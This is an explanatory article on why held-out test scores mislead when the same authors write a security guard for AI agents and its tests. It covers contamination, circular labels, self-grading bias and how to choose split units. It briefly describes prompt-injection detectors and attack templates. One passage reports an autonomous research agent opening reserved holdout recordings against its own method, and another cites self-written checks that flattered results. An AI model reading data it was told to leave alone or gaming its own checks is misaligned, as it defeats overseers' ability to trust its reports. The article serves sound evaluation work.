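# Held-out tests when the same authors write the system and its test suite

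## What a held-out test promises

A held-out test estimates how well a system will handle cases it has never met. Developers set some of their data aside, build and adjust the system on the rest, and then score the finished system on the part they set aside. The practice comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model can fit the quirks of the examples it was built on and so score much better on them than on new ones. Developers of security tools for AI systems use it too. Often one team writes both a program to catch malicious inputs and the tests for it, then reports the program's score on a held-out part of those tests. How much that score is worth depends on what the held-out cases could have influenced, which can be hard to see.

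### Tuning split and holdout

Textbooks usually divide the data into three parts. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes using training data to set the model's internal parameters, validation data to guide choices such as when to stop training and where to put a decision threshold, and test data only to score the one procedure that the team has selected and frozen. Validation data can't provide that final score, because a team that tries thirty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has picked partly for skill and partly for luck, and the luck won't carry over to new data.

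*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide written partly for actuaries, warns that people often confuse the terms "validation set" and "test set". Baygin and colleagues classify data by use, so they count data used to decide when training stops as development data, whatever anyone calls them. For a team testing a security tool, two names are enough. The tuning split is all the cases the authors may look at and use to adjust the system. The holdout is the cases they reserve for the final score, and these must not influence the system.

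In an invented example, a team builds a guard, a program that blocks or flags malicious inputs to an AI agent (a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, on someone's behalf). The team also writes 400 test cases. Two hundred are malicious, consisting of 10 variants of each of 20 attack templates. The other 200 are benign inputs that the guard should let through. The team randomly assigns half of each kind to the holdout and the rest to the tuning split, so each has 100 malicious and 100 benign cases. The finished guard blocks 94 of the 100 held-out attacks and wrongly blocks 3 of the 100 held-out benign inputs.

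When the team reports "94% detection at 3% false positives on held-out data", it claims that those 200 cases had no part in choosing the guard, its thresholds, the exclusions or the scoring rule. Any part of that claim can be false while the others are true, sometimes without anyone changing the guard's code.

Thresholds are probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the guard scores every input between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a cut-off. The authors see the 3 false positives, raise the cut-off until 1 remains, and report 1%. That figure now describes only those hundred inputs. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list calibrating a threshold on test data among ten common pitfalls, and note that a team may struggle to reach the same operating point on real traffic. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared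 fifteen detectors of prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey it). Liu set each detector's 1% false-positive threshold on the same benign cases used in the evaluation, and said openly that this favours the detectors, since a real deployment would have to choose its threshold in advance.

Excluding cases after seeing the results can also raise the score. If the invented team decides at that point that five of the six missed attacks were "ambiguous" and drops them, detection rises from 94 of 100 to 94 of 95, or 98.9%, with the guard unchanged. Arp and colleagues say that a team must not remove cases with uncertain labels from the test data. They call any cleaning that relies on information unavailable in practice "selective snooping". The scoring rule leaves even more room for choice. For example, the team must decide whether an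 input that the guard flags for human review but doesn't block counts as a catch. Either answer is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

Baygin and colleagues put the general rule strictly. People may inspect training data by hand and change the system as a result, but on the final test set they may not, and the frozen system predicts once. Once a result has influenced a further decision, the data behind it have become development data. (Repeated use wears a holdout out even when each decision looks harmless.)

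### Contamination, circularity and invalid measurement

A holdout score can mislead for reasons that need quite different repairs, and people tend to call all of them "leakage".

A test is contaminated when information about its answers reaches the system by any route other than the ability being tested. The simplest case is a test example that appears in the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in one setting by deliberately leaking test data into the fine-tuning of a language model. With 20% of the test data leaked, the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of real positives a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked. That is enough to change how detectors rank, but hardly enough to make a useless one good.

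In a circular test, the cases or labels come from the same rules or assumptions as the system, so agreement is built in even if no answers leak. Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026), in *Deja Vu at Scale*, measured this effect in their own work. They had built a detector for duplicate steps in software test scripts and labelled 1,020 pairs of steps by hand under a written rubric. Three of the rubric's rules used cut-points on the kind of text-similarity scores that the detector relies on. When they labelled the pairs again without those scores, the detector's F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the detection strategy. Chance-corrected agreement between the old and new labels was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect, although the three authors had agreed well with one another under the original rubric (0.84 on the pairs that all of them labelled). Careful, consistent labelling doesn't remove circularity,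 because the labellers can all be following the detector's logic. The new labels were biased too, since a simple word-overlap baseline scored 0.979 against them.

A measurement is invalid when the test measures the wrong thing, which can happen even if a team keeps its holdout uncontaminated and gets independent labels. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. It reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Arp and colleagues give an example from security. If most attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, an intrusion detector may learn to recognize the address range instead of the attacks.

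Liu reports that ProtectAI v2, a detector from the same field as the guard, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing office, banking and travel tasks, and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent's detector mostly checks tool outputs. If the invented team had filled its 200 benign cases with ordinary emails, its 3% false-alarm rate could be accurate for those emails and still give a buyer almost no idea how often the guard would wrongly flag tool outputs.

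*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, offers a check relevant to both circular and invalid tests. The check measures how well a predictor that reads only surface form can match a set of labels. If such a predictor matches them as well as people do, agreement with those labels is uninformative, however high. According to the paper, this happens by default when labels come from a generation pipeline and nobody has read the cases independently. In the invented example, if all 200 attacks contained the word "ignore" and none of the benign cases did, a filter for that one word would score 100%, higher than the guard's 94%.

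The faults differ in how the score would respond to new data. If held-out cases leaked into tuning, a fresh batch of comparable cases should lower the score. If the cases come from circular rules, the score will stay high on a fresh batch from those rules until someone labels the cases without them. If the measurement is invalid, even independent labels won't help, and the team needs a different kind of case. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also treat contamination and construct validity as separate limits on what a score can support in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, but their list has no separate heading for circularity.

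The sorting is imperfect because a system can have been exposed to the pattern behind the test cases without having seen any of the cases themselves. New cases made to the same pattern won't reveal the problem.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the remedy that each type defeats. Their scheme is for someone who is about to publish a score, has already taken some precautions, and needs to know which threats remain. Earlier schemes mostly served people building detection tools. They first separate information that arrives through training from information that arrives during the evaluation run. They then divide the information that arrives through training by what it is about: the test item itself, the material behind the item, the event that later settled the answer, or the population the item came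 from.

| Type | Unit | Remedy it survives | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | None; it comes first | Holding items out; removing items and labels from training data |
| Derivative | The source document | Holding items out | Provenance control; items that need several sources combined |
| Temporal | The resolved outcome | Provenance control | Items still unresolved at the training cutoff; splits by date |
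| Distributional | The pattern | Writing new items after the cutoff | Altering items while preserving the skill tested; regenerating them from a published generator |
| Acquired | The evaluation run | Every training-side remedy, regeneration included | Clean environments, isolation, review of transcripts |

Direct contamination is any exposure to test items that holding out the benchmark would have prevented, so translated and paraphrased items count as well as exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test items reached the level of GPT-4, while filters that look for shared word sequences missed the overlap. In the guard's case, a developer might paste a lightly reworded held-out attack into the guard's instructions as an example. If the guard runs on a commercial language model, the team may be unable to find out what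 that model was trained on, in which case the honest entry is "unknown".

Derivative contamination occurs when the training data contains the material a test was built from, even if it does not contain the test itself. The authors' example is a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. The benchmark did not leak, but the reports are on the web and so in the training data, and the model can recall the association it is supposed to work out. The invented team might likewise have drawn its 20 templates from public write-ups of known attacks. Whether that matters depends on what the team claims. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the system earn its score without using the ability the score is supposed to measure. Recognising published attacks is a large part of what people want a guard to do, so the exposure matters less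 for a claim about known attacks, but it would undermine a claim about novel ones.

Temporal contamination can occur even when the sources are clean and the item is new. For example, a question might ask a model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, when the model was trained on data that extend past the discovery. The model can then reproduce the answer from its training data, even though no text in them overlaps with the item. This probably affects guards less often than forecasting systems, but it could arise if a test case involved a web domain that later news exposed as fraudulent.

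Distributional contamination involves a pattern that many test items share. Models that score highly on newly written word problems often fail once someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues therefore ask anyone reporting a score to choose a set of such changes before scoring, then publish both the original and altered scores. They treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence of distributional contamination, but not as proof. They concede that this contamination is close to invalid measurement, since it changes what the score measures, and they use the contamination label only when the training distribution is the cause.

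The acquired type happens during the test, when a system with tools finds the answers in files it can reach, online, or by getting past the barriers around it. Because this depends on the individual run, a test's makers can't rule it out for later users.

They mainly claim that a private held-out test set blocks only the direct type. Much of this follows from the definitions. Withholding a test item doesn't help when a case report is already public, a discovery is already in the news, a pattern is familiar, or a system searches for answers during the test. They admit that the scheme covers only the space it defines, not every future failure. For example, it excludes systems that tamper with the scorer, because tampering doesn't transfer information about the answers. They also provide a disclosure form and an audit of published documents, but the audit concerns whether outsiders can apply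 the categories, so it can't show how much each type inflates a score.

The distributional type has at least one good measurement. The training data for PIGuard, one of the detectors Liu tested, included 1,116 inputs from a benchmark called BIPIA, which divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. Liu searched the published training data and found none of the test-half attacks. PIGuard nevertheless caught 95.1% of injections carrying those attacks, compared with 97.9% across both halves. Liu attributes this to one generator having produced both halves. On AgentDojo, at the same 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1%, though it caught 52.7% on τ-bench. The separation between training and test data was incomplete, because 31% of BIPIA's clean emails appeared in the training data. Still, a team that reported only the 95.1% would have been reporting a genuine held-out score.

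Liu also found a case where seeing test attacks during training didn't help a detector. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench outputs, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were unseen, but it suggests that overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate scores.

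### When the team grades itself

A team that writes both the guard and the tests is exposed to all of this, and its members also know the tests. An engineer who wrote an attack template can remember it while writing the guard's rules. The template can then influence the rules even though no file passes from the holdout to the tuning split, and drawing the holdout at random doesn't prevent this. The scheme of Angulo and colleagues has no obvious place for this kind of leak, since the information comes neither from a training corpus nor from anything the guard does during the run.

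The best numbers on self-assessment come from bioinformatics. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) followed pairs of methods for cleaning up one kind of genetic data. In the papers that introduced them, the newer method beat the older in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. When people with no stake in either method compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of the time, so some of the advantage was real. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study was small, the person extracting the results knew which papers were which, and the researchers couldn't compute confidence intervals. They give a convincing explanation of how the gap can arise without bad faith. Authors look for a bug when their own method does poorly, but accept a poor result from a rival's. They may also choose to report the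 datasets and metrics on which their method does well.

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, thought the subtlest cause was that researchers tend to optimise a new method to the datasets they use during development. Those researchers mostly chose from existing datasets, whereas the guard's authors write their own. One would expect this to strengthen the tendency, though neither study tested that.

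*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a detector that finds edits which suppress false alarms in collections of security rules. Its authors had refined the detector against the same collection they were measuring, and they wrote that this refinement was no reason to trust it. So they drew 120 edits, shuffled them, hid the commit messages and had one person label each edit by hand. They say a second rater would be the most valuable addition anyone could make.

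## How tests shape the system when one team writes both

Information travels between a system and its tests by several paths, so a team that writes both should list the paths, and which way information goes on each, before choosing precautions. A second rater, for example, would catch labels that follow a detector's own logic, but wouldn't help if an author remembers the test cases while writing rules, or if the team used the same list of attack phrases for both the guard and its tests.

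### Two directions of fitting

Authors can raise the score by fitting the system to the tests, as when a developer sees the guard miss a held-out attack and adds a rule for it. They can also raise it without changing the guard, by writing cases it already handles or dropping the ones it gets wrong.

When the same people write the system and its tests, a freeze (declaring a test set, a system or a scoring rule fixed from some point on) blocks only one of these directions, and which one depends on what they freeze first. Suppose the team in the invented example freezes its 400 cases before writing any of the guard. It can't have dropped the cases that the guard fails, because there is no guard yet, but the authors then spend weeks writing rules while knowing what the cases contain. If the team instead freezes the guard and writes the tests afterwards, it can't have written rules to fit those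 tests. But the authors know which wordings the guard catches, and after months of thinking about certain attacks they will probably write more of the same kind.

Freezing the tests first also protects less than it seems to, because authors usually have a design in mind before they write any code. If they plan for the guard to match phrases, they are likely to write attacks that contain recognisable phrases.

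*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) is an example of the guard-first order. It presents a program that checks each action an AI agent is about to take, such as a shell command or a web request, and allows it, warns, blocks it or asks for review. Yang wrote both the program and its tests, and warns of "self-refereeing", in which the tests come to reflect the system's strengths. To guard against this, Yang froze the rules of version 0.4.0 and then wrote a second set of 630 scenarios, covering kinds of software that the first set had left out. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario. The reported 96.7% accuracy is therefore the score of rules that Yang had repaired on the same cases, and Yang says it doesn't measure performance on unseen ones. The frozen rules' score on the 630 scenarios before any repair would be a better measure of that.

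The table lists the paths for a team like the invented one. Its last two columns give the two precautions teams most often rely on.

| Path | Direction | Does freezing the tests first block it? | Does locking the holdout files block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's memory | Guard fitted to tests | No | No |
| A shared threat model | Both | No | No |
| A shared generator or phrase list | Both | No | No |
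| Labels from the guard's own rule | Tests fitted to guard | Only if the rule doesn't exist yet, even as a plan | No |
| One language model writing rules and cases | Both | Partly: the model can't copy from the guard's code | Partly: the model's habits remain |
| A coding agent reading the repository | Guard fitted to tests | No | Yes, if the agent really can't open them |
| Cached features and thresholds | Guard fitted to tests | No | Only if the lock covers everything computed from them |
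| Cases kept or dropped by score | Tests fitted to guard | Yes, if the list never changes afterwards | No |

### What the author remembers and assumes

The author's memory is hard to inspect because it leaves no file behind. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes how held-out data can influence a model through its author, using his own program, which listens to live concerts by the band Goose and names the song. Suppose he scores a model on held-out recordings and learns that it often confuses two songs, "So Ready" and "Arrow". He looks at both, adds a feature that measures rhythm, and scores the model again. The held-out labels never entered the training computation, but they still changed the model. Excluding unusually short tracks because they lowered a metric has the same effect, and so does stopping work once the score looks acceptable. He adds that the knowledge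 stays in the project's history even if he moves to a fresh copy of the code, throws the score away or has another agent repeat the run.

In Meiklejohn's case the author learns something by seeing a result, whereas the guard's authors know the attacks before any result exists. A log of every time someone saw a holdout score would record only Meiklejohn's case. Searching the code wouldn't help either, because a rule an author wrote from memory of the holdout looks just like one based on general knowledge of attacks.

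Even an author who forgot every test case would still have the same threat model, or picture of who attacks the agent and how. Ordinary software has this problem too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that a test suite written by the process that wrote the code "inherits the author's assumptions" about what the code should do. The suite will therefore confirm that the program does what its author expected. As a remedy, the paper discusses tools that don't depend on those expectations, such as a proof checker, or a fuzzer that feeds a program odd inputs and checks for crashes.

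A guard doesn't crash when it lets an attack through, so there is no equally simple way to detect the failure. The closest is probably to run the agent in a sandbox without the guard and see whether the attack achieves its aim, such as sending the user's emails to a stranger. This would settle whether an input is harmful without relying on the authors' judgment, but they would still choose which inputs to try.

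### How a guard can score 100% and catch 40%

Suppose instead that the invented guard's rules catch exactly the 20 templates in the team's suite, and that attackers use 50 templates equally often, including those 20.

The random split puts 100 of the 200 malicious cases in the holdout. Each comes from a template that the guard has a rule for, so the guard blocks all 100, and the team reports 100% recall (the share of attacks caught). In use, however, only 40 of every 100 attacks come from the team's templates. The guard blocks those and misses the rest, so its true recall is 40%.

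A reviewer checking for leaks would find none, because the tuning code never opened the holdout and no case appears on both sides. A bigger holdout would only make the error look more certain. With 100 attacks blocked out of 100, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that recall is above 97%, and blocking all of 10,000 variants of the same templates would raise that bound above 99.9%. The bound is correct for inputs made from those 20 templates but doesn't cover the other 30. Keeping all ten variants of a template on one side of the split would expose a guard whose rules came from the tuning templates alone. It wouldn't expose this one, because its authors had all 20 templates in mind when they wrote the rules.

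More generally, let *k* be the share of real attacks that use templates the authors know. Then

true recall = *k* × (recall on known templates) + (1 − *k*) × (recall on unknown templates).

The holdout estimates only recall on known templates. In the example, *k* is 0.4, and the guard's recall is 100% on known templates and 0% on unknown ones, so its true recall is 40%. A better guard that also caught half of the attacks from unknown templates would have a true recall of 70% but the same holdout score of 100%. The suite contains no information about *k*, so the original guard would also score 100% if *k* were 0.9 and its true recall were 90%.

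The best argument for letting authors write their own tests is that they know the threat better than anyone they could hire, which amounts to claiming that *k* is close to 1. That may be true of a narrow tool with a short list of known abuses, and authors can work to raise *k*. Yang drew scenarios from incident reports, records of agent behaviour and public catalogues of attack tactics, and tried to pair each dangerous action with a harmless one that looks much like it, so that a simple keyword filter couldn't score well. A baseline of fifty hand-written patterns missed 88.4% of the actions Yang had labelled for blocking. That is good evidence that the suite isn't trivial, but it isn't evidence about *k*. To estimate *k*, the team would need to take attacks collected by other people and count how many fit a template it already had.

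In real suites, small details such as invented names often show that one team wrote both the system and the tests. Some of the scenarios in Yang's first set of 300 use made-up addresses like evil.com, and four rules match names of that kind. Yang keeps those rules in a separate file that the benchmark program loads but the deployed guard doesn't. AgentTrust gave the right verdict on 97.0% of the scenarios with the four rules and 95.0% without them, a difference of six scenarios. Yang reports the lower figure as the headline result.

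That covers four rules, but there are 170 others. Yang sets aside 96 of the 300 scenarios as a test split and says that no thresholds were tuned on it, but also says that all 300 drove the development of the rules. Yang's history of the project, which scores every version on the current scenarios, looks about as one would expect if they did. The version with 22 rules got 44.3% of verdicts right, the one with 68 rules got 94.0%, and the one with 86 rules got 97.7%. After Yang added 84 more rules, the score was 97.0%. Part of the early jump came from a repair to the policy engine, so the new rules don't account for all of it. By the end, one could hardly tell from the suite whether another rule helped.

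### Labels and cases that depend on the guard

If the guard's own rule produces the labels, the scorer can count the guard's misses as correct. Suppose the invented team labels its cases with a script that marks an input as malicious when it contains any phrase on a list, and the guard uses the same list. The script labels an attack that contains none of those phrases "benign", the guard lets it through, and the scorer counts that as a correct decision. If 15 of the 100 held-out "benign" inputs were really attacks of this kind, the team would report 100% recall and no false positives, while the guard had caught 100 of 115 attacks, or 87%.

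A person labelling data with a written rubric is better than a script, but may still follow the detector's logic, as Mughal and colleagues found when they relabelled their own data. Yang assigned AgentTrust's labels alone under a written rubric and published a procedure that outsiders could use to measure how far they agree.

The choice of cases can depend on the system as well. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) describes making a "frozen holdout" of 68 office-style tasks for AI agents. Xiao drafted candidate tasks in batches, ran the graders on prepared standard answers, and then tested six models on the tasks. Xiao tended to keep a task if some models passed it and others failed, if it spread out their scores, or if it revealed something about safety. Tasks were revised or removed if they were too easy, if every model failed them in nearly the same way, or if their graders looked unreliable.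 Xiao fixed the list only after these changes.

The freeze applies only after that date, so it can't undo the earlier selection. Xiao acknowledges this, calling the result a "deliberately diagnostic stress set" and saying it is not a permanently unseen private test.

Selecting tasks this way suits Xiao's purpose of telling systems apart, because a task that every model passes adds nothing to a comparison. But it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Across 37 entries, agents solved an average of 66.4% of the tasks at least once in three tries, and 28.9% on all three. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would succeed at ordinary office requests, since Xiao had removed the easy ones. Selection can also disturb the ranking. Because a model's result on a task is partly luck, one panel model's unlucky failure can make a task seem to separate strong models from weak ones. If any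 of the six panel models are also among the 37 entries, their scores aren't quite comparable with those of a model that had no part in choosing the tasks.

Xiao allows repairs to faulty graders after the freeze, and asks that each repair come with file fingerprints from before and after and a record of the results it affects. Some graders are broken, so a ban on repairs would be worse. But someone who has seen the results still has to decide which failures came from a faulty test. The bioinformatics researchers described by Buchka and colleagues looked for a bug when their own method did poorly, and a team that grades its own guard will be tempted to look for faults in its graders when the guard does poorly.

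A small team seldom has a panel of six models and often uses the guard itself instead. Suppose the invented team drafted 25 templates and tried an early guard on them. The guard missed every variant of five templates, and the team dropped those five as unrealistic. Recall was 80% on the full draft and is 100% on the remaining 20 templates, although the guard's rules have not changed. If the team then splits the 20 templates at random, the holdout will contain only templates that the early guard caught. Hashing and dating the 20 templates preserves this selection.

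### Language models as authors

Many teams now have a language model write both the program and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests. They had five models write solutions to tasks from three public programming benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. From the solutions that gave wrong answers, they discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then kept the one for each task whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that it wrote without the code. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect.

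Their explanation is that a model bases each new piece of text on the text already in its context, so a mistake in the code is repeated in the test's expected answer. The test then passes even though both it and the code are wrong. A model that can see the guard's rules when it writes attacks will presumably tend to write attacks in the terms of those rules, though the size of the effect could be quite different than for small programming tasks.

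Hiding the code from a model keeps the code from influencing the model's tests, but the tests can still be bad. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct, human-written program. The suites accepted it in only 30% to 56% of cases. They rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs, depending on the model. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rejected the fewest wrong ones. The figures for wrong programs rest on only 7 to 20 repositories per model and have wide error ranges.

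*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compared the builder's own tests with an independent verifier's tests on faults planted in working programs. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on 1, and the same on 34. The builder typically failed by implementing a subtle interaction correctly and then not testing it, so its tests missed faults planted there.

Two of the paper's other results complicate the simple advice to use a different model for testing. A verifier from another provider did worse than one that used the builder's own model on 13 faults, better on none, and the same on 33. A tester also has to be good at testing, and choosing a different provider doesn't ensure that. In a pilot of 20 tasks with precise specifications, the researchers saw no gap between the builder's own assessment and the hidden tests, except in one case where the hidden tests required something the specification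 hadn't settled. That should reassure people who write well-specified functions, but it shouldn't reassure people who write guards much, because "block malicious inputs" leaves nearly everything to interpretation.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, cites work by Guo and colleagues in which self-written checks gave favourable results while performance in protected deployment tests got worse.

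### Agents with access to everything, and the files they leave

A coding agent can open every file in a project within seconds, including the ones its instructions tell it to leave alone. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, documents a case from the concert project. His autonomous research program, built from language models, proposed experiments, ran them and decided what to try next. Its written method reserved five songs, with 25 recordings at the time, for one final test. While the program was still choosing its method, it opened 22 of those recordings, covering four of the five songs. A label in a data file marked the songs as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them.

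An agent asked to raise the guard's detection rate could also fit the guard to the held-out tests if it found the holdout folder while looking for examples of attacks. Even without copying a case, an agent that reads the evaluation report and bases the next rule on it is doing what the human researcher did with "So Ready" and "Arrow", only faster.

Information about held-out cases also remains in files that nobody thinks of as test data. Meiklejohn's rule is that derived files inherit the role of their sources. If held-out recordings went into an average that the program uses to normalise its inputs, the average has been exposed to the holdout. The same is true of a threshold chosen from a sweep that included test outcomes, or a list of candidates ranked by held-out performance. For the guard, such a file might be a similarity index built from all 400 cases, or a settings file left over from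 a run on the whole suite.

After Meiklejohn abandoned two of these research runs, which he calls notebooks, his project removed 1,120 derived files. They were 51 arrays of pitch measurements from improvised passages, 153 variants of other features from those passages, 320 sliding-window variants, 325 summaries of single tracks and 271 other feature files. An earlier clean-up had missed them because they were in shared storage outside the project folder. A later notebook had already loaded 131 of them while calculating a cut-off.

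He cautions that 1,120 isn't a count of leaked files, because the purge mixed files from both notebooks and the surviving audit doesn't trace each file to one of them. In the first notebook, values came from a split that had leaked. In the second, the files relied on a way of dividing songs into composed and improvised parts that would have been wrong even on a clean holdout. The number doesn't measure damage either, since removing the 131 files that the later notebook had used changed its cut-off only slightly. The more useful finding is that the project had no record of where each file came from. One of its integrity checks passed because the two values it compared came from the same contaminated computation.

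### Separate packs from one harness

A team might hope to avoid these problems by generating two sets of tests, developing on one and reporting results on the other. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a similar split to validate the ProofAgent Index, a score meant to show whether an AI agent is ready for production. The index combines scores for the agent's behaviour, its instructions and context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's controls over it. For each of twelve agent configurations, the same harness (software that runs an agent through scripted situations and scores the result) made two packs of traps. A development pack of 25 turns produced the index, and an exam pack of 10 turns, with different traps, decided whether the configuration passed or failed. Bousetouane writes that this separation "prevents direct circular validation".

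The index ordered the outcomes very well, with an AUC (the chance that a random pass outranks a random failure) of 0.98. Eight configurations failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs of one failure and one pass. The passing configuration had the higher index in 31 pairs and tied in the other.

Disjoint packs ensure that no configuration's index came from the same turns that decided its outcome. Later in the paper, Bousetouane narrows the claim to match, saying the validation is not circular "with respect to trap exposure". But the same harness wrote both packs, and the same scoring model and protocol marked them. If the harness misses some kind of failure, it misses it in both. Like two halves of one exam, the packs can agree closely even when they test the wrong thing. The result is decent evidence that the harness is consistent, but showing that the index predicts failures in production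 would require outcomes from outside the harness.

The published values fit this reading. The behaviour mark alone, which comes from the development pack, perfectly separates the configurations that pass from those that fail, as one would expect if both packs measure the same thing. All four passing configurations have marks of 96 or more, and no failing one is above 52.04. The behaviour mark's AUC on these twelve configurations is therefore 1.0, but Bousetouane reports 0.80 and uses that figure to argue that the full index is needed. The configurations were easy to sort in any case, since the rule "fuller context, and not the smallest model" gets all twelve outcomes right without any index.

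The hypothetical team's random halves have the same weakness. The same authors wrote both halves, so a guard that does well on one should do well on the other, regardless of how it would handle attacks from other sources.

### Using the suite as a regression test

A team can rerun a self-written suite after every change to check that the guard still blocks what it blocked before. Fitting does no harm here, because the claim concerns only the known cases. Meiklejohn notes that a recording heard during debugging can still serve as training data or as a regression fixture, meaning a fixed example that the team reruns after changes. It can no longer independently confirm a recogniser that it helped to tune, or any later version that inherits the tuning. He adds that in a small project, every concert he holds back is one he can't use to find out what is going wrong. His answer is to debug freely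 on the recordings he has already opened and keep a smaller sealed set to test a single frozen candidate.

Konstantinou and colleagues note that most tools that generate regression tests assume the program's present behaviour is correct, so the tests can't reveal a fault that is already there. If the guard wrongly lets an attack through when the team records its expected results, that becomes the expected result, and a test will fail when a developer later fixes the guard.

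## Choosing which cases must stay together in a split

A regression suite can contain any cases, but a holdout has to differ from the tuning split in a way that fits the team's claim. If the suite contains several versions of one attack, randomly splitting individual cases will usually put some versions on each side, and the score will partly measure how the guard handles near-copies of cases it was tuned on. A team can prevent this by choosing a unit of splitting, which is a group of cases that must stay on the same side, and assigning whole groups at random.

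### Getting the unit from the claim

If a team claims that its guard will block new wordings of attacks it already knows, splitting single cases at random is a fair test. If it claims that the guard will block templates nobody tuned it on, all the variants of a template have to stay on the same side of the split. The same reasoning applies outside security. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which texts people prefer. They split the data by context, such as the prompt or question a text responds to, so a model couldn't gain by remembering that a certain prompt attracts popular answers.

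The table gives common choices for a guard. An attack family here is a set of templates that use the same trick, such as hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation.

| Claim about the guard | Unit to keep together | What the two sides can still share |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks new wordings of known attacks | The single case, after removing copies | Templates and everything below |
| It blocks new templates of a familiar kind | All variants of a template | Attack families, phrase lists, authors |
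| It blocks kinds of attack absent from tuning | All templates in a family | Authors, writing style, kinds of benign text |
| It works on material from elsewhere | Everything from one source | Public write-ups that several sources drew on |
| It will work on later attacks | Everything from one period | Whatever attackers keep reusing |

(A split by date is only as good as the team's evidence of when people wrote the cases.)

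A coarser unit isn't always better, because it leaves fewer units to test on and fewer to tune on.

Benign cases need grouping too, though teams tend to think about it only for attacks. If the invented team's 200 benign cases came from one company's emails and one company's web pages, a random split would put emails and web pages on both sides, and the holdout would contain no benign text from an unfamiliar source.

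### What a random half does to the templates

In the invented example, the team drew 100 of its 200 malicious cases at random for the holdout. Take any template, with its ten variants. The chance that all ten land in the holdout is

(100/200) × (99/199) × … × (91/191) ≈ 0.077%.

The chance that all ten variants land in the tuning split is the same, so a given template's variants all end up on one side about 0.15% of the time. In about 97% of such splits, all 20 templates have variants on both sides. The team's 94% is therefore almost no evidence of how the system would do on a twenty-first template.

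Suppose instead that the team picks four templates by lot, holds out all their variants (40 cases), and tunes the guard on the other sixteen templates. The guard then blocks all 40. That doesn't make its miss rate zero, so the team should ask how high the miss rate could be without making this result surprising. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing *n* cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

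upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 40, the upper bound on the guard's miss rate is 7.2%. But if a guard that blocks one variant of a template always blocks the other nine, the 40 cases give only four independent observations, one per template. With *n* = 4, the bound is 53%. A guard that missed half of all new templates would still block all four about one time in sixteen.

The truth usually lies between these figures. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per group. *ρ* runs from 0, if cases in a group are no more alike than any others, to 1, if they always give the same result. With ten variants and *ρ* = 0.5, the 40 cases are worth about 7, and the bound is about 34%. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a holdout without misses, since every case gave the same result, but they can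 get some idea from earlier versions of the guard. If an early version missed every variant of five templates and caught every variant of the rest, as in the invented 25-template draft, *ρ* was 1.

Adding variants therefore does little to lower the bound. When *ρ* is 1, a thousand variants of each of the four templates would still leave it at 53%, whereas 40 templates with one variant each would bring it to 7.2%. Even if the guard missed no attacks, the team would need 29 held-out templates to get the bound below 10%, which is more than the 20 it has written. Holding out all 20 would leave none for tuning and still give a bound of 14%. These figures also assume that the held-out templates are a random sample of the attacks the claim covers, but templates written by the guard's own authors are not a random sample.

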